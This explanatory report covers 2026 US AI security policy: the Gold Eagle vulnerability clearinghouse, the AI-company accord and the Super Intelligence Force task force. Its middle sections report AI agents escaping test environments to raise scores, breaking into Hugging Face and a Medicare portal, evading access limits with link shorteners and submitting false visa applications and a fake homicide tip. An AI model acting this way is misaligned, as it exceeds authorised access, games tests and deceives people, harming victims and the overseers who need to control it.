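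A security researcher finds the mistake by running an AI model over the code. Gold Eagle is supposed to help even before that, by coordinating the searches so that ten teams do not scan the same program while another goes unchecked. This can work only for people who take part. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers around the world would "keep scanning whatever they want". She thought it more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

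The researcher then submits a report through VINCE, which is open to anyone, according to Cybersecurity Dive. She could also write directly to the volunteers who maintain the software. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, does not expect people to take a flaw to Gold Eagle first, but thinks they will use it when a flaw needs national coordination. A flaw that affects substations in 30 states would be a good candidate.

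Next, Gold Eagle checks for duplicates. If a utility and an equipment maker reported the same mistake that week, it should merge their reports with the researcher's. CISA is involved at this stage because it helps run the clearinghouse. It has described the software's purpose as the "ingestion, validation, and deduplication" of reports made with AI.

Someone must also confirm that the flaw is real. Automated tools analyse the report first and pass it to the CERT Coordination Center, a team at the Software Engineering Institute that works with software makers on disclosure. Moussouris said the centre could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. But Lorenc thought false reports had become less of a problem, because organisations using Mythos and similar models had learned to filter them out.

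A team of government and industry engineers then ranks the flaw. CISA probably has the most to contribute here, because it has a catalogue of exploited flaws and the ranking method in its June directive. A flaw that could disconnect substations should come before one that crashes a photo editor, even if the photo editor has far more users. It is less clear who decides if CISA and the Treasury disagree about, for example, whether a flaw in the grid should come before one in payment systems.

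The volunteers write the patch, perhaps with help from the engineers. The makers of the substation equipment must then add it to their own products, and each utility must test and install the new version. This can be the slowest part. Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks says in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) that patching industrial equipment is harder than running a software update. A utility may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Until then, CISA can advise it on other protections, such as disconnecting the equipment from the internet.

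The announcement has to be timed carefully because it also shows attackers where to look. Equipment makers and utilities need a private warning first. When Gold Eagle launched, officials were still building a way to send these warnings without leaks. Until the patch is ready, the report stays in a database with reports of many other unfixed flaws. Moussouris called such a collection "a juicy target for adversaries".

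Once the patch is out, CISA can publish an alert explaining which equipment is affected and what to do. If attackers begin to use the flaw, CISA can add it to the catalogue and set a deadline for federal agencies. In October it gave agencies until Thursday the 29th to fix flaws that could let hackers take control of government web servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*). A privately owned utility would receive the same information but no binding deadline.

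### Partners and critics

The White House named the government departments behind Gold Eagle but described the companies only as "open-source software partners" and American infrastructure companies. Anthropic has said it would take part, and a White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use Mythos. In June, the administration had forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model, Claude Fable 5, offline because of security worries, and it did not relax the order until weeks later.

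Companies had already started similar projects. The Linux Foundation runs one called Akrites, with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and Chainguard runs Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. IBM and Red Hat have a third, Lightwell. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software security firm Corridor, saw "no need for the government to step in". Lorenc was more welcoming and hoped the projects could agree on whom to tell about a flaw and in what order.

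The electricity industry supported the aim. Coe told S&P Global that utilities should use the new models for defence, since adversaries would use them to attack. He added that if AI finds flaws faster, government and industry must also produce and install fixes faster. His association was already running an Energy Department-funded programme to assess the security of public power utilities, and it extended the application period through July so that more could join. The association was preparing its members for the same threat, but that is not evidence that Gold Eagle had helped any of them.

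Utilities already faced a threat from hackers. On the day Gold Eagle launched, CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that Russian hackers were targeting vulnerable network equipment in the energy, communications and financial sectors. In April, CISA had warned utilities about hackers linked to Iran.

Other sectors were still learning what Gold Eagle meant for them. WaterISAC, the water utilities' information sharing centre, sent its members a notice two days after the launch (*White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026)). Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that small operators and local governments could gain the most, because they often cannot find flaws on their own (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*).

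It was unclear whether companies would share what they found. Shane Barney, the security chief at Keeper Security, told the same outlet that the government had given few details about how it would protect companies that volunteer information. A company that reports a flaw with no fix yet may fear lawsuits or trouble with a regulator. The law firm Steptoe noted that operators would also have to work out who in the company may report a flaw and what information stays legally privileged.

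Gold Eagle depends for much of this protection on the 2015 information-sharing law, which at the time of the launch was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A senior White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension. Wiley Rein suggested contracts as a possible substitute, but they would take longer to arrange and might not offer the same protection.

The sharpest criticism concerned the Treasury's leading role. The choice had some logic, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But Moussouris pointed out that software makers and the people who find flaws in their products have decades of trust in the CERT Coordination Center and working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury has neither the relationships nor the mission. Stamos said that Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness of software flaws, and that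 the government should restaff the agency and rebuild its partnerships instead of creating something new.

CISA had experience with this sort of work. In 2021 hackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, an open-source tool contained in many other programs, often without their owners' knowledge. CISA, companies and others spent months finding and fixing the affected software, according to CyberScoop's report on Gold Eagle. In 2026, AI may instead produce many such flaws at once.

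CISA seems to have had a larger part in Gold Eagle than the order's word "consultation" implies. CISA said in August that it was helping to run the clearinghouse, and in September Wiley Rein listed it as one of the three managing agencies, alongside the Treasury and the Defense Department. CISA was also about to lose its vulnerability response chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who planned to start a new job in November after nearly six years at the agency (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

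The administration does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has received, confirmed or fixed. A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive wrote that it was unclear how much value the programme would create. Moussouris had urged the Treasury to record a baseline at the start and publicise its successes, partly because researchers and companies have little reason to send their findings to a new office that cannot show what it does with them.

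## The AI agent incidents and the September accord

Gold Eagle deals with software flaws. Over the summer of 2026, the White House also had to deal with AI companies that had lost control of their agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some agents broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. The companies often disclosed these break-ins late, and it was unclear whom in the government they should have told.

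### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. It had already reported the attack to the local police without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its own models had carried out the attack, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

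OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models left the test environment and attacked a real company, apparently to get a better score. Axios reported that hundreds of agents took part and coordinated on a message board.

Booth wrote that the breach had limited immediate consequences, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. In late September, after two months of further discoveries, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still called it the most severe event the company had seen.

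Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagreed with the many headlines that said the agent had "gone rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He thought the agent had cheated on a test. That is less frightening than a rebellion, but it is little comfort to a power company, because it means an agent can be dangerous without any hostile aim.

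Other companies soon made similar admissions. Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations, which it did not name. It had reported four cases by the end of September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In early August, Meta disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment. AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

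### The Medicare portal

The best-documented delay was in Australia, where the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, personal information or passwords. This was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges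 to rebuild trust* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training and testing that it began after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until the next afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September, 96 days after it happened.

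OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice what its agent had done, and another 29 to tell the Australian government. The news then took nine days to get from Services Australia to the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials, and four more to reach the public. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay and the Australian government for the last 13 days, some of which went into confirming that the flaw was real.

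Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). He also objected that OpenAI's only notification had been an email to a generic inbox. OpenAI apologised on 29 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it should have told Australia in mid-August, but had wanted to investigate first to give a full account. The company promised money for cyber defences and a local response team.

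The same review found breaches at the Victorian health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. OpenAI decided the episode at the Institute of Health and Welfare was not serious enough to disclose, because the agent's activity "seemed consistent with public access". That explanation is hard to reconcile with the timeline, which shows that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data.

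### American websites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used American government websites in unexpected ways, collecting public information from the Census Bureau and two Securities and Exchange Commission sites. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had entered accounts, taken private data or changed anything at the commission, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

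Transluce, an AI research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt was crude and failed, and the department found no damage. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) described a second failed attempt, on Canada's national archive. They also found agents probing the websites of the White House, the Defense, Justice and Commerce departments, and agencies in five states, sometimes against the sites' rules. They found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information, and could not trace all of the activity to OpenAI.

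These incidents did little or no known harm, but they happened over the summer and the public did not hear about them until late September. Part of the story came out only because Transluce found traces on the open web and took them to OpenAI. Former officials had already warned in August that autonomous agents might accidentally intrude on government systems, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*.

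The next day Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider a problem. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

The tens of thousands of incidents are probably less serious than they sound. The total includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. For example, Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in one experiment, but the task was impossible without escaping. AI companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large total.

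People in the industry disagreed about whether similar incidents would happen again. Some at OpenAI thought the Hugging Face attack was a one-off, because it involved an unreleased model and an unusual test, and controls had since improved. OpenAI said its current monitoring would have caught the Australian breach and alerted staff. Other executives and safety researchers told Axios they doubted companies could prevent all such behaviour, because nobody can foresee every route a persistent agent might try.

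### Whom to tell

Hugging Face called the police, and OpenAI wrote to a tip line. In the United States, OpenAI was contacting affected organisations one at a time and had written its own framework for deciding what to disclose.

None of the federal arrangements for reporting cyber problems suited these incidents. Gold Eagle and VINCE, the reporting platform it relies on, take reports of software flaws. A break-in to someone else's network by a company's AI agent is a different kind of event, even if the agent used a flaw to get in. The 2022 incident reporting law covers operators of critical infrastructure, and its implementing rule was still unfinished. Trump's June order required nothing of AI companies.

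In September, AI companies evidently had no settled channel for reporting incidents. As late as mid-November, Emil Michael, a Defense Department official and vice chair of the task force, was describing progress on national standards for these reports, according to The Express Tribune. Suppose a company had discovered in August that one of its agents had been inside a water utility's network in June. It could have called CISA, or the FBI if it was willing to report itself to criminal investigators. It could also have emailed only the utility, where the message might have gone unread.

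### The calls for a slowdown

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together, arguing that new models need more time for proper evaluation. According to Riley (2026) in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported him. Top AI executives also asked for stronger federal and international regulation. Axios traced these calls to the Hugging Face attack and the incidents that followed.

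The companies showed little sign of slowing down. On 29 September OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more independent in everyday life, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This does not show that the executives were insincere, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Amodei wanted a coordinated slowdown for that reason.

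Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, rejected the idea in a CNBC interview at the end of the month. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he said. Clayton regards AI as a national security matter and told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He and Amodei seem to disagree mainly about whether it is more dangerous to release inadequately tested models or to let another country take the lead. Days later Trump put Clayton in charge of the task force, so it was unlikely to recommend a slowdown.

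### The accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed for their companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, while Altman spoke at the company's developer conference that day. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, were not among the six. The group also did not include any foreign developers or any of the power, water or banking companies that an escaped agent might damage.

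Trump also signed an order that day making "super intelligence" the government's official term for AI, according to Mascellino. The order changed only the name. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

The accord itself is short, a page of text and a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino described:

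- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
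- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, a task that a working group would later take on. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The clause about hacking is an obvious response to the summer's incidents, but the commitments mostly concern how information moves inside a company. In Mascellino's account of the terms, companies have no duty to tell the government or a victim about an incident. If the accord had been in force in June, better controls might have stopped the Medicare breach or detected it sooner. If they had failed, OpenAI's board committee should have heard about the breach in August, but OpenAI could still have waited until 10 September to write to Services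 Australia without breaking the accord.

### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". He also said it was "almost like a constitution, in a way", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Unlike a constitution, which courts can enforce, the accord created no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) pointed out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

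"Morally binding" seems to mean that a company that broke its word would risk public embarrassment, the president's anger and perhaps the regulation mentioned in the accord. These are real pressures, especially for companies that want government contracts or are about to sell shares. The administration had also shown in June that it could act forcefully without an accord, when it made Anthropic take two models offline. But moral pressure works only if people learn about the failure, so it is weak against a company that does not disclose an incident.

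The administration thought cooperation would work better than regulation. Vice President JD Vance praised this approach at the signing of the accord, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The task force's charter soon added a warning against "overregulation and regulatory capture", in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors.

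OpenAI's conduct offers some support for this view. It found the Medicare breach by searching billions of its own test and training runs, and Services Australia began to investigate only after OpenAI wrote to it. A company that expects a penalty for whatever it finds has less reason to search that hard. The day before the signing, OpenAI also announced that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model tends to deceive users.

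But on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the outside audits and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is reasonable because the pledge relies so heavily on auditors.

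A voluntary pledge lets even a well-meaning company delay disclosure. OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to give Australia a complete account. A legal deadline would not allow companies to wait for that reason. Under the 72-hour limit planned for infrastructure operators, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by about 15 August, almost four weeks before it did. But a deadline would not have shortened the weeks it took OpenAI to notice the breach, and somebody would still have had to define which incidents must be reported.

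Five days after the signing, Trump announced the task force. Clayton said it would report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI, including how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches.

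## How the task force was set up in October 2026

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Sunday 4 October 2026 on his social media platform, Truth Social. He wrote that its job was to organise the government's work on AI so that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). He put leadership first, but also promised to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives.

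The task force was to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump did not explain how it would reach the thousands of companies and local governments that run American infrastructure, including power and water utilities.

The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. This gives it a much shorter route to the president than CISA, whose director reports to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

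### The members

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Riley called him the administration's second "AI czar", an informal title for the official who leads on AI policy. Clayton was fairly new to intelligence work, as the Senate had confirmed him only in July. He is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and was later the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan.

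He had some experience of late disclosure from his time at the commission. In September 2017 he announced that hackers had broken into the commission's filing system the year before. Five months later the commission issued guidance on when listed companies should tell investors about cyber incidents.

The three vice chairs come from different parts of the government. Andrew Ferguson, a former solicitor general of Virginia, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can investigate companies and sue them for deceptive or unfair practices. Of the four leaders, he probably has the most direct legal power over AI companies. His commission can do less about infrastructure, because the law exempts banks and common carriers, such as telephone companies, from much of its authority.

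Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the federal workforce. He was previously managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In his June order, Trump had already instructed Kupor's office to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists.

Emil Michael, a former senior executive at Uber, is an under secretary at the Defense Department and its chief technology officer. The department supports Gold Eagle and defends its own networks, but it does not normally deal with civilian utilities.

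None of the four has run an agency whose main job is defending civilian networks. Clayton has come closest to regulating critical infrastructure because the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the stock exchanges.

Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also serve on the task force, Riley wrote, citing The Wall Street Journal. Bessent's department houses Gold Eagle, so at least one member has a direct part in the government's existing work on AI and software flaws. Condoleezza Rice, who was Secretary of State under George W. Bush, and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was AI czar until March, advise from outside the government, although Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, counted Sacks as a member.

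Neither Riley's list nor Ruberry's includes Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, who is the cabinet secretary who would normally speak for CISA. He is probably not a member, but neither list is presented as complete. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, is also missing from both, yet he received one of the main jobs at the first meeting, so an official can evidently work with the task force without being an announced member.

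None of the named members runs infrastructure, either. Infrastructure operators had helped write the advice of the AI safety board that the administration abolished in March 2025. Under the new arrangement, officials are supposed to consult them, among other groups.

### The charter and its limits

The task force formally adopted its charter on 15 October, but the text existed earlier, because Riley quoted from it on the day of the announcement. The charter directs the task force to "develop plans for responding to SI-enabled threats to our society". In the same sentence, it warns that overregulation and regulatory capture would "stifle innovation and competition".

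The term "SI-enabled threats" clearly covers a hacker who uses a model to attack a bank, and it could also cover an AI company's own agent breaking into the bank without instructions. In both cases, the group must plan a response, but the charter's quoted language does not make it responsible for carrying out the plan.

The charter's warning about regulatory capture may have been aimed at the heads of the leading AI companies, who had asked for stronger regulation in September. The task force could cite it to reject such requests, but could equally use it to resist a weak rule that the companies had written for themselves.

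The group's main product is a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due within 120 days. Ruberry added that it would determine what the federal government is responsible for. According to Riley, the group will then recommend how agencies can respond better to security breaches under their existing powers. Better use of those powers may not solve the main problem if it is that no law requires an AI company to report a break-in.

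The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Congress did not create it or give it powers, so it cannot fine an AI company, subpoena documents or order a utility to replace vulnerable equipment. CISA cannot do most of those things either, but it has a budget from Congress, a legal duty to help operators who ask, and a narrow subpoena power.

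The task force has no statutory authority, but its members keep the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's commission can sue, and the Defense Department can decide whose products it buys. An AI company would therefore be unwise to ignore a letter from the task force.

### The visa applications

The task force acted before it had held an official meeting. On Thursday 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the department's public web form, one in May and 19 in August. A department official said none of the applications had gone through processing and the model had not compromised any system (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Separately, police in Philadelphia said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model.

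Anthropic informed the task force on 9 October and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) the same day. The report sorted the incidents into four kinds. In the first, Anthropic's model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In the second, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, which seems to describe the visa applications and the false tip. In the third, it got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. In the fourth, it used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

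Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. Some of the cases involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies, and the company said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

In a statement that Curi and colleagues published in full, the task force's leaders described the same events more harshly, referring to "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". They told Anthropic to be open with the affected organisations and the public, and to help anyone who had been harmed.

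Both descriptions have some basis. Filling in a public form is not a break-in, and 20 unprocessed applications did little damage. But a false visa application is a deception whoever submits it, and a false murder tip can waste detectives' time on an unsolved case. Running commands on someone else's server through a software flaw is closer to what most people mean by hacking.

The leaders then demanded that every AI company "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and work with the affected organisations to prevent a repeat. Disclosure was "not optional", and the task force would not tolerate "delayed notification". In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

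The demand has no clear legal basis. The statement cited a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading AI companies, apparently meaning the September accord, and told companies to honour their obligations. But the accord was voluntary and does not appear to require companies to report incidents to the government. The task force applied its demand to all AI companies, including those that had signed no agreement. Curi and colleagues noted that it also did not make clear what would happen to a company that did not comply.

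"Immediately" also needs a definition. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, which was 1 to 2.5 weeks later. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Anthropic was faster, but it would still have missed the 72-hour limit planned for infrastructure operators. The application from May went undiscovered for around four months, and a rule about prompt notification would not shorten that delay.

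The task force asked for both quick notification and quick publicity without distinguishing between them, which raises another difficulty. A water utility with an unrepaired flaw in its controls benefits from being notified quickly, but quick publicity could be dangerous. Anthropic's report did not name the organisations involved. The company said that some had asked it not to, and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. The public learned about the visa applications because a State Department official confirmed them.

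Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Without that access, a model cannot send a form to a real agency during a test. However, some of the reported incidents happened during the company's everyday internal use of Claude, which the measure does not cover.

A stern public statement may convince other companies that the task force is serious. But Anthropic had reported the incidents itself, so the statement may also make companies reluctant to be the first to report an incident.

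### The first meeting

The task force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October. It agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). PCAST's members come mostly from outside the government. Trump re-established it in January 2025 with his AI adviser, then Sacks, as one of its two chairs.

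PCAST is to examine three areas. The first, cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, includes both hackers who use powerful models and agents that enter a hospital's network on their own. The second is biosecurity and "dual-use applications", meaning technology that can do both good and harm, such as a model that could help design either a medicine or a poison. The third is "model control and accountability", which presumably covers the agents that escaped in the summer and who is responsible for them.

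The PCAST report will probably supply much of the material on risk for the task force's own report, but it does not seem to cover AI's opportunities or the government's handling of breaches, which Clayton also promised to address. A panel of scientists and executives can judge how capable the models are, but it would probably need someone who works with small utilities to tell it whether they are ready for an attack.

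The other jobs went to officials. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and Cairncross lead a working group on the September accord. Through the group, the government takes part in the companies' work on safety standards. Cairncross was a natural choice because his office had been meeting with AI and security companies since April.

The task force was also to have a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection, though the FTC already handles consumer protection. Kupor reportedly took on infrastructure protection and AI's effect on jobs. Jobs are a reasonable subject for the government's personnel director, but infrastructure is a stranger fit, because his office has no regular dealings with power, water or phone companies. CISA exists largely to work with those companies.

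The task force's members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported and Stan relayed. That account is consistent with the charter and with the administration's preference for voluntary measures. If it is accurate, the members did not discuss a rule requiring companies to report, even though the task force had told companies six days earlier that reporting was "not optional". Clayton called the meeting "very good" in a CNBC interview the next day and said that it built on the accord.

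### A reporting system for AI companies

Michael's assignment was to turn the demand of 9 October into a working procedure. He is building a system through which AI companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan. (A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety restrictions.)

His first problem is deciding what companies must report. If they reported all the tens of thousands of incidents under review in September, the serious cases would be hard to find. But if they reported only harmful incidents, the government might never hear about an agent that tried 50 passwords on a power company's control system and failed. Jailbreaks are even more common, and a company could reasonably ask whether it must report each one or only those that produce something dangerous.

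The warning also has to reach the people who need it. Suppose an AI company finds that its agent entered a regional bank's network. The company reports this to Michael's system, and under the statement of 9 October it should also tell the bank directly. Once CISA's rule takes effect, the bank may have to report the same incident to CISA within 72 hours. The government would then have two reports, perhaps in different departments, and the AI company's might contain a detail that the bank's security team needs but doesn't have. Someone would have to recognise that both reports describe the same incident.

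A system run from the Defense Department could do this if it passed reports on quickly. The department has plenty of technical staff and is used to handling sensitive information. But a small bank or utility has probably never dealt with the department, and may not know what to make of a call from the Pentagon about an AI agent.

### The deadline

The task force's report is due on 12 February 2027 if the 120 days began when it adopted the charter, or on 1 February if they began with Trump's announcement. Early coverage gave only the length of the period. Gold then reported that the period began with the charter's adoption, and Stan described it the same way, so 12 February is better supported.

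Both dates fall after Democrats take control of the Senate in January. That change matters less because the task force's recommendations are supposed to rely on powers that agencies already have rather than on new legislation. The date may also slip, as Gold Eagle's did.

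## CISA's absence and the dispute over it

The day after Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, Geller reported in Cybersecurity Dive that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. On 2 November, Geller reported that experts thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security without CISA. By then the task force had held its first official meeting, and CISA still had no public part in it.

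### Unnamed, unconsulted or unwanted

The administration did not name CISA. Trump's announcement did not mention it, none of the task force's four leaders works there, and none of the jobs reported from the first meeting went to it. The job of protecting infrastructure reportedly went to Scott Kupor, whose office handles federal hiring. Geller described CISA as "left out of public discussions" about the task force, which leaves open whether anyone had spoken to it privately.

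It is much harder to tell whether the task force consulted CISA in private. According to a White House official cited in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026), Jay Clayton had worked closely with the National Cyber Director's office, the National Security Council, the NSA and other agencies as head of the AI effort. The article did not name the other agencies, so CISA could be one of them.

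The task force could also have drawn on CISA's knowledge through the National Cyber Director's office. Sean Cairncross, then its director, was helping lead the task force's working group on the September accord. Months earlier, his office had borrowed Steve Casapulla, the head of CISA's infrastructure security division, to be its assistant director for policy, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026). Casapulla knows the operators' problems well, but there is no public sign that he worked on task force business.

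Even if the task force did consult CISA, it may not have listened. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, joined the White House's early calls with technology companies about AI models that can hack, but a source told Axios in May that he had not had much influence on the process.

The White House may have left CISA out on purpose, but nobody has shown that it did. Trump's grudge over the 2020 election would be a motive. However, his June 2026 order gave CISA's director several jobs in AI security, and he later nominated a permanent director.

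Trump may instead have chosen people he trusted without asking which agencies deal with infrastructure, and left out CISA without meaning to snub it. The members named in news coverage do not seem to include the Energy Secretary or the head of the EPA either, though their agencies are responsible for electricity and water. Their apparent absence fits this explanation, but the explanation is also a guess.

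### What officials have said

The White House does not seem to have explained CISA's absence. Its closest reply came on 24 November, when spokeswoman Liz Huston responded to wider questions about who was running the country's cyber defences. She told Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, that Trump had made cybersecurity a top priority, and cited the creation of the task force as an example. She also described the administration's work as a "whole-of-government approach", which might include CISA, but she did not say how.

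CISA's spokesperson told Sabin that the agency fully supported Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee for director, and praised his technical expertise. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had promised to revitalise CISA in June, before the task force existed. Neither statement explains why CISA has no announced role.

Members of Congress have commented more on CISA's condition than on its place in the task force. In May, Gary Peters, the top Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, told Axios that "starving CISA of personnel, resources and leadership" put national defence at risk. After LoSapio's hearing, Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat on the committee, told Sabin that the nominee lacked the independence the job requires.

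James Lankford, who is likely to be the committee's top Republican next year, wants CISA to help federal agencies find flaws, install patches and buy technology wisely, all of which are part of its work on federal networks. He may not have meant the list to be complete, but if CISA did only those things, it would have little to offer a task force on infrastructure.

### Who knows how a substation works

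The headline of Geller's October report said the task force faced "expertise" challenges. Suzanne Spaulding, who ran the office that became CISA, had made a similar argument to Axios in May about the White House's response to Anthropic's Mythos model. She said CISA should not wait for orders and needed to be "part of developing that plan, part of understanding the risk". The task force is now supposed to develop such plans, and its leaders are mostly lawyers and investors.

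A task force that lacks expertise could give harmful advice that sounds sensible. For example, it might recommend that every operator install security fixes within three days, because attackers can use AI to exploit new flaws very quickly. A bank could perhaps manage that, but an electricity company might have to shut down equipment to install a fix, and a faulty fix could cause the kind of blackout the rule was meant to prevent.

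Technical failures in November showed that this danger is real. Within days, American flights stopped, Microsoft's Outlook email service failed around the world and banks slowed down. *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Homeland Security and intelligence leaders told a House committee the disruptions came from routine maintenance and patching.

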